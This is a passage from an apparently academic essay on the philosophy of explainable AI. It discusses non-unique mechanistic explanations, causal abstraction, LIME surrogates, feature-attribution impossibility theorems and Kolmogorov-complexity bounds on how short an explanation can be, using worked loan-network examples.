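Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation is true if it matches the model's "ur-explanation", the idealised explanation of the model's behaviour on a set of inputs in terms of the structures the model has learned. They hold that each model has only one ur-explanation. They allow that it may be uninteresting, since some models have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They also accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on what that person knows and wants to do, so different people may need different descriptions of the same ur-explanation.

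Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for such a target by adapting an argument for scientific realism. Hilary Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it would likewise be a miracle for a network to predict new cases extremely well if its internal representations did not correspond to anything in the world. They also argue that it would be a miracle for a researcher's explanation to correctly predict a network's activations layer by layer, including under interventions, if that explanation did not roughly correspond to the ur-explanation.

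This argument gives reasonable support for thinking that a successful explanation has got something right, but much less for thinking that it is the only correct one. If two incompatible explanations predicted the same activations and passed the same intervention tests, the argument would support both equally. Researchers can test whether this happens in practice by building networks small enough to search completely.

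### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the stated criteria single out one explanation from its rivals. They counted two explanations as rivals only if both aimed to explain the same behaviour using the same simplification strategy, but differed in the algorithm they proposed or in where they placed it in the network.

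Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute exclusive-or perfectly. They searched it in two ways, one for each of the field's main strategies.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, ran each one without the rest of the network, and kept the 85 that got every answer right. For each of these, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. The circuits had 535.8 such interpretations on average and 45,543 in total.

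The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. After discarding mappings that a smaller one made redundant, they had 159, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first figures are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

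Some of these rivals differ less than one would expect from the numbers. For one circuit in another exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues print all 24 interpretations. The first two differ only in what the last neuron computes. If x and y are the two neurons that feed into it, it computes "not x" in one interpretation and "y and not x" in the other. These formulas give different results only when x and y are both 0, which never happens when the network runs on an ordinary input. An experimenter could force both to 0 and see what the network does.

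Other interpretations in the list differ because they use different cut-offs. The same first-layer neuron is read as "not both" if the cut-off is −0.003 and as "neither" if it is 0.321. Like p in our second network, this neuron has three levels, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. An interpretation limited to "yes" or "no" has to merge two of these levels, which an explanation that allowed three values would avoid.

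So better experiments and a richer vocabulary would remove many of the 45,543 interpretations, but a smaller share of the 159 mappings, which had already passed every interchange test. A few of those mappings could be harmless if a network keeps the same information in two places, since both locations would then be correct. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the mapping between a network and an algorithm is not unique. But redundancy cannot explain how two different algorithms both got perfect scores.

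Results from tiny networks that compute a single logic gate may also not apply to large ones. The tiny networks have more capacity than they need, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained networks of a fixed size to learn more gates at once, up to four. Beyond four, the number did not change significantly. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit. We do not know how many valid circuits a language model contains, because nobody could list all its circuits. Méloux and colleagues reasonably put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks.

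### How any network can match any algorithm

In the experiments on small networks, each variable of the algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. In larger networks, a variable often seems to be spread over many neurons, each of which helps represent several variables. Researchers therefore allow an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables without losing any information. They swap the new variables between runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map to make the interchange tests succeed.

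Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map from network to algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. Their proof covers the kind of intervention researchers use in practice, where the swapped values come from actual runs. It assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is. Every layer must also keep different inputs distinct and have, for each possible output, a state that leads to it. Finally, the network must have enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's steps.

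An exclusive-or network shows roughly how this works. Suppose the four inputs produce four different states in its hidden layer. We can write a table that assigns each state the correct values of "a or b" and "a and b". An interchange intervention may then require a combination that no input produces, such as "a or b" being false while "a and b" is true. Either-not-both outputs 0 for that combination, so we assign it an unused state of the hidden layer from which the network also outputs 0. Either-not-both then passes every test. With other tables, one-without-the-other and far stranger algorithms would pass too. They pass because of how we choose the table, and the network only has to distinguish the inputs and be able to produce both outputs.

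Our network with r and s is an exception because it does not keep (0, 0) and (1, 1) distinct. Large language models are probably not exceptions of this kind. Sutter and colleagues show that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct before training.

A map that exists in theory might still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. In one task, Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters had to complete sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names.

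With a complicated enough map, the algorithm matched models of every size almost perfectly, including the two smallest, which had never learned the task. It also perfectly matched untrained models with random weights. On a different task, which asks whether two pairs both contain equal items or both contain unequal items, the match with a small untrained network exceeded 80 per cent.

A network with random weights has not learned any method of completing sentences, so the map must have supplied the method. A perfect score on interchange interventions is therefore poor evidence about a network unless we also know how much the map could do by itself. This resembles an old philosophical argument that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, if we can interpret its states however we like. Many philosophers thought that stricter conditions, about causes and about what would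 happen in other circumstances, would block the argument. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the theorem as in effect a stronger version of the argument, since causal abstraction already includes such conditions.

The theorem does not show that all explanations of a network are equally good. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting, because building it takes perfect information about the network and the inputs. A map they trained had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. A description of how a model handles names in general should also work for new names.

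### Restricting the map

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps, which in this method amount to rotating or reflecting the space of activations. The theorem then no longer applies, and the results look more sensible. In the largest Pythia model tested, a complicated map matched the algorithm at every stage of training, but a linear map came close to a perfect match only once training had finished. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

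But this reply assumes that networks encode variables linearly, which is an open question. A linear map can only find variables that are encoded this way. Many researchers believe that networks encode most things linearly, but there is strong evidence that some networks encode some things nonlinearly. If a linear search fails to find a variable, the network may not use it, or may use it in a form the search cannot detect. Researchers therefore cannot settle how networks encode information with a method that presupposes the answer. Sutter and colleagues admit that their results make the linear hypothesis look attractive but that they cannot turn this intuition into an argument.

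Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes cases where such a map combines causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable a researcher was looking for. More flexible maps raise the risk. With one of them, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends more flexible maps where simple ones fail, because networks may well use complex representations. Researchers must accept some risk of missing a real variable or finding a false one, and there is no agreed way to balance the two.

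I think testing a map on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar names, is a better safeguard than banning complex maps, because it does not assume any particular form of encoding. It is still incomplete, because its effectiveness depends on how different the new inputs are. In the main experiments, the complicated maps also worked on new examples of the same kind.

### Demanding several kinds of evidence

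Researchers can also require an explanation to pass more than one kind of test. A popular extra criterion is sparsity, which favors explanations that use fewer components, but it could not single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They see more promise in requiring explanations to account for all of a network's states, and in a framework borrowed from neuroscience that checks each explanation against many criteria.

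The most useful tests are those for which rival explanations predict different results. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state which operation a component performs, then work out where and when an intervention should have an effect, which quantities should change and which should stay the same. Forcing x and y to 0 in the printed circuit would be such a test.

Comparing rival explanations can be laborious, since every pair may need its own experiment, and researchers can only test rivals that someone has thought of. The experiments also may not leave exactly one explanation. If one does better on sparsity and another on unfamiliar inputs, somebody has to decide which criterion matters more, because the network's weights don't determine this.

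### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Anani and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee of stability, one of the demands. Their method works with any existing procedure for finding circuits. It takes a set of examples of a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, deletes each example with a fixed probability, and runs the procedure on those that remain. It repeats this many times with new random deletions and counts how often each component of the network is part of the circuit. The certified circuit includes components found in more than a fraction τ of the runs and excludes those missing from more than a fraction τ. The method abstains on the rest.

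For every component on which the method does not abstain, the decision would stay the same, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, after any r additions, removals or replacements in the set of examples. The formula for r, where p is the probability of deletion, is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With a threshold of 0.95, r, the number of changes the guarantee covers, is 5 when the deletion probability is 0.9 and 0 when it is 0.5. To protect against even a few changes, the method therefore has to find circuits from a small fraction of the examples.

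Anani and colleagues tested certified circuits on image classifiers and on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer components than those from the ordinary procedures, and their accuracy was up to 56 per cent higher. The certified circuit for the African crocodile kept neurons that respond to teeth. The method abstained on a neuron that responds to birds, which was presumably a candidate because of the background of some photographs.

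A stable explanation can still be false. A procedure that always attributed a refused loan to h₂, whatever the examples, would be certified as perfectly stable. Two procedures could also each produce a certified circuit for crocodiles, and the circuits could differ. The accuracy figures do not rule this out either, because they measure whether a circuit gives the right outputs, which is behavioural faithfulness. The certificate does show that a circuit does not depend on a few particular photographs.

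### Accepting more than one explanation

The last reply is to accept that there can be more than one accurate explanation. Often the explanations don't conflict. We can describe the exclusive-or network by its weights or as detecting one input without the other, and both descriptions are true at different levels of detail. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed much the same through training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, the higher-level description may be more informative because it applies to more than one snapshot of one model.

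This does not help with the rivals that Méloux and colleagues counted, because they deliberately held the level of description fixed. "Either, not both" and "one without the other" are both accounts of the intermediate steps, and only one of them is true of the network with r and s. Méloux and colleagues mention physics as a field where such rivals coexist. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

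A pragmatist would say that rival explanations are not a problem as long as each lets people predict and control the model. This argument came up in a dispute over distributed alignment search. Critics argued that the method's interventions can activate pathways that are dormant when the network runs normally, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the method's explanations still let people predict and manipulate what the model does.

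That is a good defence of the method as a tool, but it is too weak as an account of accuracy. A model-specific explanation is meant to be true of the model's workings, and someone who asks only for prediction and control has given up that requirement. A more modest pluralism keeps the requirement but treats accuracy as relative to a stated range of inputs, level of detail, set of permitted maps and set of interventions. Several explanations may then be accurate at once, while others are still plainly wrong, as either-not-both is for the network with r and s. Anyone who calls an explanation accurate must therefore say which of these choices its accuracy depends on.

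## Whether a simplified stand-in can explain the model it approximates

People fit a surrogate to a model's outputs alone, so nothing guarantees mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the surrogate's steps match the model's own. Critics conclude that surrogates explain nothing. Defenders reply that scientists explain a great deal with simplified models that are partly false. Both sides usually argue about the same method, LIME.

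### How LIME builds a surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one decision by approximating the model near that one input, usually with a linear formula:

1. Describe the input in terms a person can read, such as which words a text contains.
2. Make many altered copies of it, for example by deleting words.
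3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a formula with few terms to the recorded outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
6. Report the terms with the largest coefficients as the features that mattered most.

In symbols, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

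Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, z′ is the readable description of that copy, π(z) is that copy's weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g.

We can try a simplified version on the loan network. We keep the refused applicant's income at 4 and debt at 3, vary only the years in the job from zero to four, and halve each case's weight for every year it differs from the actual two. The best-fitting line is then 2.2 − 1.5 × years.

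| Years in the job | Weight | Network's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −4.5 | −3.8 |

The bank lends when the score is above zero, so the surrogate gives the right decision in every row. But it gets the effect of job tenure wrong. On the surrogate's line, each extra year lowers the score by 1.5 points, while in the network the first year raises it by one point and each later year lowers it by two.

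If we had used only the copies with one, two and three years, the line would have had a slope of −2, exactly as in the network. The explanation therefore depends on how much we let the copies differ from the applicant. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, point out that mathematics does not settle this choice, nor how to measure the error, how to penalise complexity or which formulas to count as readable. In practice, LIME samples the altered copies at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in the explanations.

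LIME can still be useful. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, non-experts used it to identify which of two classifiers would do better in the real world and to greatly improve an untrustworthy text classifier by reworking its features.

### A rule that is right about 90 applicants in 100

Suppose the bank explains all its decisions with the surrogate from earlier, "we refuse anyone whose debt exceeds 70 per cent of income". Of its last 100 applicants, 90 had been in their jobs for two years. The rule matches the network's decision for those 90 but for none of the other ten.

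Five of the ten match our refused applicant except that they have been in their job for only one year, so they get loans even though they break the rule.

The other five each have an income of 4, a debt of 2.5 and four years in the job. Their debt is 62.5 per cent of their income, so they pass the rule, but the network scores them at −2 and the bank refuses them the loan. The bank cannot use the rule to explain the refusal. With two years in the job instead of four, they would have scored 2 and got the loan.

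The 90 per cent figure also depends on who applies. If more people with four years in the job apply next year, agreement between the network and the rule may fall even though neither has changed.

Even among the 90, the rule can get the reasons wrong. Our original applicant, with a debt of 3, learns of the 70 per cent limit and tries to reduce the debt to 2.8. That would be enough today, with a network score of 0.5, but the reduction takes a year, and by then the applicant has been in the job for three years. The network's score is now −1.5, and the bank refuses again. The rule predicted the first refusal correctly but misled the applicant because it left out tenure.

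### Is every surrogate wrong somewhere?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. Part of her case, which Babic and Cohen restate, concerns fidelity. If a surrogate matched the original model on every possible input, the two would be the same function. A bank, for example, could then discard the original and use the readable surrogate. So a surrogate that is worth having alongside the original must differ from it on at least one input.

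That is a good argument against treating a surrogate as a copy of the whole model, but a surrogate that is wrong somewhere can still be right about this applicant. The line with a slope of −2 is exactly right between one and three years in the job. An explanation also doesn't have to be a copy of the model. "With one year less in the job, you would have got the loan" is true, although it leaves out nearly everything about the network and could not replace it.

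In another respect the argument is too generous to surrogates. A surrogate that matched every output could still be wrong about the steps, as either-not-both was for one of the exclusive-or networks. (How close a much shorter description can get to the original is a mathematical question of its own.)

Critics also object that a surrogate runs a different algorithm. The bank's rule compares the ratio of debt to income with 0.7, but the network never computes that ratio. Philosophers call this the rationalization objection, because the surrogate resembles a reason someone invents after the event. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". They worry partly because of the law. A 2022 Canadian bill, for example, would have required organisations to give people "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction".

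The objection applies if the bank tells applicants that its model compares debts with 70 per cent of income, which is false. But the bank could truthfully say that people with two years in their jobs get the same decisions as they would under such a rule, though this describes only the model's behaviour. A surrogate can also identify a real factor while misdescribing how the model uses it. The network does use debt, so the bank could truthfully say that debt was a factor in the refusal.

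### Must an explanation be true?

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez holds that explanation is factive, meaning that both the explanation and what it explains must be true. Otherwise we would have to accept that the phlogiston theory explained things, although there is no phlogiston. He then argues that explanations of opaque models cannot meet this condition, because nobody has the access to the models' inner workings that a true causal explanation would need.

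He gives up on using surrogates to explain a model, but he thinks they can still help people understand it, because understanding can rest partly on falsehoods. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels, but people understand the network better because of it. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false.

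Páez also discusses an opposing example from Duncan Pritchard. If you believe that vandals burned down your house when the cause was faulty wiring, you do not understand why it burned down. This seems compatible with the bridge example, because Newtonian physics is only slightly inaccurate about the forces on the bridge, whereas your belief about vandals is wrong about the cause. Some philosophers therefore require only the central claims behind someone's understanding to be true.

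By that standard, the bank's rule partly succeeds. It correctly identifies debt as a factor in our applicant's case, but it leaves out tenure, which the applicant needed to know about before waiting a year.

Páez wants surrogates to be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations". He is more critical of methods that only let people change inputs and watch the outputs. He says these methods give people generalisations on a weak basis, and that real knowledge of what would have happened otherwise has to come from knowing how the model works. But a surrogate fitted to inputs and outputs has the same weak basis. Presenting the results as a decision tree makes them easier to read but adds no evidence about how the model works.

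I think Páez is right that explanations must be true, but wrong to conclude that opaque models have none. "The score was low because h₂ was active, and without h₂ the bank would have lent" is a true, though incomplete, statement about the loan network's internals. Whether researchers can find such statements for large networks depends on experimental results, not on the definition of explanation.

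### What an ideal gas leaves out

The philosopher Fleisher, another optimist, keeps the word "explanation" and compares surrogates to idealised models in science. As Knoks and Raleigh summarise his account in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, people understand why something happened if they grasp information about the relevant causal patterns and can use it. Scientists often get such information from models that are false in known ways. Fleisher sees no reason in principle why people could not also get it from LIME.

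The ideal gas law shows why this is plausible. It relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas by

PV = nRT

where R is a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. Neither is true, but in ordinary conditions the difference is tiny, and leaving it out makes a simple pattern visible.

LIME can work in the same way. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* discusses a well-known case in which Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a network that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies. LIME showed that the network was relying on snow in the background. The linear formula behind this result identified the feature that mattered and exposed a real fault, though it was certainly not what the network computed.

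The analogy is weaker when we ask how people know that an idealisation is harmless. Physicists can calculate what the ideal gas law leaves out. The van der Waals equation corrects for the attraction between molecules and for the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in 25 litres, the pressures from the two equations differ by less than half a per cent. In a quarter of a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62. Physicists can use this comparison to decide when to stop using the simpler law.

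Knoks and Raleigh argue that the user of a surrogate is usually in a worse position, because nobody knows how the network gets from input to output. Nobody therefore has a clear idea of what the surrogate leaves out or when that might start to matter. In the loan network, we can see that tenure begins to count against our applicant after one year, because that is when h₂ becomes active. Someone who had only the line 2.2 − 1.5 × years could not know this.

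Fleisher responds to this kind of worry by pointing out that scientists often have access to a phenomenon only through their models, and judge the models by how well they predict. The history of the gas laws supports him up to a point. Robert Boyle published his law about pressure and volume in 1662, long before anyone could say how real molecules depart from it, and people could still use the law and test it. But the law only described how gases behave, and physicists needed a theory of molecules to explain why. A well-tested surrogate seems to have the same standing as Boyle's law did in 1662. It reliably summarizes what the model does within the tested range.

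The surrogate's users have one advantage over Boyle, because they can run the model on new inputs as often as they like. If they had compared the surrogate's line with the network's output at zero and one year, they would have seen that the first year raises the score. An idealisation is harmless if what it leaves out would not change the answer to the question being asked. People can often check this for questions about outputs, but they cannot learn from more runs of the same kind whether the surrogate's steps resemble the model's.

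Knoks and Raleigh reach a similar view. They agree with the optimists that there is no barrier in principle, but they think the pessimists' worry will remain pressing until someone finds a principled way to tell a useful simplification from an oversimplification.

### The kind of reasons people give each other

Zerilli questions whether people affected by a decision need an account of the model's workings. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations behind the vote, such as a wish to protect recreational facilities, rather than see scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that explanations of automated decisions can often take the same form, if they are short and let people predict the model's outputs much better than chance.

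For this, Zerilli borrows Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Chess players can predict a chess program this way, by assuming that it wants to win, without studying its code. Similarly, one could treat "snow means wolf" as a belief of the image classifier. Zerilli supposes only that this way of talking helps people predict the classifier, not that it literally has beliefs.

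Short explanations can predict a model's results surprisingly well. Zerilli cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of a tool that US law enforcement agencies use to assess the risk offenders pose. The tool used 137 variables, but the offender's age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict its results.

Zerilli also offers an example that shows the limits of his standard. In it, a model predicts reoffending from criminal history and age, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate might give race as the reason for a high score, although race is not one of the model's inputs. Zerilli admits that this would be somewhat misleading, but considers it valuable if it predicts the scores, because it reflects a real correlation. That is fair if the question is who gets high scores, but if a court wants to know whether the model uses race as an input,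 the surrogate gives the wrong answer, however well it predicts.

Zerilli defends the lower standard partly by comparing machines with people. Human decision-makers also give simplified reasons that may not reflect how they reached their decisions, and he sees no reason to expect more of machines that do the same jobs. This comparison may show that it would be unfair to ban a model because its explanations are imperfect, but it does not make those explanations accurate. If a judge sincerely misstates why she imposed a sentence, her explanation is still wrong even if other judges make the same mistake. Zerilli accepts that people need deeper explanations when a system malfunctions or when a short explanation fails to predict its behavior.

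*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar comparison with human experts but focuses on scientific discovery. A feature attribution might suggest that a network that diagnoses a disease relies on a particular biological marker. Researchers can then test whether the marker is related to the disease. Oh asks only for "bounded factivity", meaning truth within openly stated limits, and wants researchers to keep checking the results against evidence.

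This is a good reason to use surrogates in research. But the experiment on the marker helps to explain the disease rather than the network. It would be just as informative if the attribution had been wrong about the network and the researchers had been lucky. Since a false account of a network can lead to a true discovery about the world, the discovery is weak evidence that the account was true.

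### Attributions that can do no better than guessing

Oh's defence excludes methods that perform no better than random attribution. Some popular methods may be among them, at least for certain questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on feature attributions that satisfy two conditions.

Completeness means that the attributions for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output there and its output at some reference point b, such as a typical applicant:

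φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(b)

(Some methods use an average output instead of a single reference point.) Linearity means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs:

φ(αf + βg) = αφ(f) + βφ(g)

SHAP satisfies both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight line from the reference point to the input.

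The theorem is that for any moderately rich class of models, a complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing at predicting how a model behaves. Neural networks are easily rich enough. The theorem applies to several questions that people commonly use attributions to answer, including how the model behaves near a given input, whether it relies on a spurious feature, and what someone should change to get a different decision.

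Two invented loan models that use only debt illustrate the problem:

- Model A: score = 2 − debt
- Model B: score = 2 − 2 × debt + 3 × max(0, debt − 2)

Both models give a score of 2 to an applicant with no debt and −1 to an applicant with a debt of 3. With no debt as the reference point, completeness requires both models to attribute −3 to the second applicant's debt. But if that applicant pays off half a unit, the score rises to −0.5 in model A and falls to −1.5 in model B. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell whether a small repayment would help.

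The same construction works in models with many inputs. The difference between B and A is a function of debt that is zero at both points, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give it an attribution of zero. Because both methods are linear in the model, adding this difference to a larger model changes how that model responds to debt near the applicant but leaves every attribution unchanged.

The theorem shows only that methods such as SHAP can fail, and they may work better on many actual models than on model B. Oh overstates the result in reporting that many popular methods performed no better than random attribution. The theorem doesn't directly cover LIME, whose coefficients need not satisfy completeness.

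It still allows many tests designed around a specific question. Bilodeau and colleagues find that once someone has defined the task concretely, running the model repeatedly can beat many complex attribution methods. For models A and B, a single run with a debt of 2.5 shows whether the repayment helps. Our original applicant could ask the bank to run the loan network for someone with three years in the job at different levels of debt. The runs would show that the debt has to be below 2.5, which the applicant needed to know before spending a year paying it down to 2.8.

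*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a different, later impossibility result: no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose the bank records both income and tax paid, which contain almost the same information. One round of training may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another may produce an equally good model that relies mainly on tax. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and tax first for the other, but a stable ranking would be the same for both. A complete ranking (in a different sense from before) could not leave income and tax tied.

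That is a problem for a bank that retrains its model every month and wants to give customers a consistent account of which inputs matter, but it doesn't prevent anyone from explaining one particular model. The two models rely on different inputs, so accurate explanations of them should differ.

### Using a readable model instead

Rudin would avoid the difficulty by building models that people can understand, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* goes further and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It also criticizes most people for not even trying to build an interpretable model. If age and previous convictions are enough to predict the results of a tool with 137 variables, that criticism seems fair in at least some cases.

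Babic and Cohen also prefer interpretable models to explanations after the fact, but they expect that in medicine and elsewhere the most accurate system will sometimes be one that nobody can make interpretable. They think regulators should openly face this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Readability is also a matter of degree. Páez quotes Zachary Lipton's remark that deep decision trees and unwieldy lists of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

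Oh argues that Rudin's position is closer to using surrogates than it looks, because an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a surrogate simplifies a model, and neither has perfect fidelity. But Oh overlooks that we are trying to explain the decisions, not the world. If the bank decides by the 70 per cent rule, the rule is the exact reason for every refusal, even if it predicts defaults poorly. When the network makes the decisions, the same rule only approximates the reason.

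For the same reason, Rudin's proposal does not help explain a model that already exists. A bank that replaces its network with a readable rule can give exact reasons to everyone who applies from then on. But the rule cannot explain why the network refused an applicant last year, because it played no part in that decision. Researchers who want to know how a particular language model produces its answers have the same problem, because studying a different model, however readable, would not show them.

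## How short an exact explanation can be

The bank's 70 per cent rule is much shorter than the network it stands in for, and it gets some applicants wrong. A longer rule could get more of them right. Mathematicians can work out the minimum length a rule needs to get all of them right.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs f(x) for every input x. The measure also applies to a single string of symbols. *Algorithmic information theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) counts any program that prints the string and then stops as a description of it. Regular strings have low complexity, while the complexity of a random string is about equal to its length.

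Suppose the bank switches to a form with 20 yes-or-no questions and a model that answers "lend" or "refuse". There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill in the form, so a table of all the model's answers takes 1,048,576 bits. If the model lends to everyone who ticks "yes" an odd number of times, a one-line program can replace the table. If the bank instead chose each answer by tossing a coin, the shortest program is almost certainly the table plus a brief instruction to look up the answer.

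Switching from one programming language to another changes K(f) by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever f is. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives the standard proof. A program written in one language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the program. That length could be larger than K(f) itself for the loan network with eleven parameters, but it hardly matters for a description of a million bits.

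### Most functions have no short description

There are 2^1,048,576 ways to fill in the table, and each is a different function. Programs are strings of bits too, and fewer than 2^1,048,566 of them are more than ten bits shorter than the table. Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 1,024 (2¹⁰) has a program that saves more than ten of the table's 1,048,576 bits. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* states the general rule that at least a share 1 − 1/2ᶜ of all strings of a given length cannot be shortened by more than c bits.

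Tolerating errors helps less than one might expect. If a description may be wrong about 10 per cent of the forms, it can serve for every function that differs from it on at most that many. To count these functions, we need the binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the number of bits per form needed to record which forms are wrong when a share p of them are. The record takes no bits if none are wrong, and one bit per form, as much as the table, if half are. H(0.1) is about 0.47, so a description that may be wrong on a tenth of the forms can serve for about 2^492,000 functions. Covering all 2^1,048,576 functions therefore takes at least 2^557,000 descriptions, so describing a typical function takes about 557,000 bits, or 53 per cent of its table.

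| Answers that may be wrong | Bits a typical function still needs, as a share of its table |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 50% | Almost 0% |

The last row is easy to check, because either "always lend" or "always refuse" is right about at least half the forms.

### A description shorter than K(f) is wrong somewhere

The counting argument covers typical functions. Rao proves a result about every function, which makes Rudin's informal argument about surrogates exact. If an explanation g has a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model f, there is at least one input on which they differ:

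1. Suppose that g is simpler than f but gives the same output for every input.
2. Then g and f are the same function.
3. The shortest program for g is therefore also a program for f.
4. So K(f) is no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

(Rao requires the gap to be larger than some constant, but the proof works without it.)

The theorem's limit is K(f), which may be far below the model's file size. The theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation will make at least one error. Suppose the bank lends by a one-line rule, except that an employee has changed the answer for one of a million possible forms. Twenty bits are enough to identify that form, so K(f) is at most slightly higher than the complexity of the rule. An explanation that gives only the rule will be wrong about one form in a million.

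The theorem does not imply Rao's conclusion that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Rao assumes that the error stops being negligible as the gap in complexity widens. The 53 per cent figure shows that this is true of typical tables, but to apply it to a particular model, we would first have to know that the model's behaviour resembles a typical table.

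### A limit that depends on the task

Rao's theorem also leaves the bank a way out, which is to look for a simpler model that predicts equally well. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a bound that rules this out for some tasks. They make four main assumptions:

- The model is a program that takes an input x, may use random numbers, and stops with probability one. It therefore gives every possible output y some probability Q(y|x). Language models and image generators fit this description.
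- An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate all these probabilities from it, as precisely as anyone likes.
- We measure the model's performance by −log₂ Q(y|x), where y is the right output. This is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the right output.
- We measure the difficulty of the task by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

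If programs are strings of zeros and ones, the theorem is that for every model, input and output,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the maximum number of bits per character (seven for plain English text), and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The same inequality holds on average over any set of inputs.

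The proof uses the explanation e as part of a program. The model's probabilities can be calculated from e, and a standard coding method then gives likelier outputs shorter codes, so the code for y has at most about −log₂ Q(y|x) + 4 bits. Together, e and this code are enough to produce y from x, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The logarithmic term comes from the bits needed to mark where one part ends and the next begins.

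For example, suppose it takes 10,000 bits to specify the right answer to a question, even for someone who has the question, and the model gives this answer a probability of 2^−3,000. The explanation has to supply the other 7,000 bits, which is about 1,000 characters if we ignore the constant and the logarithm.

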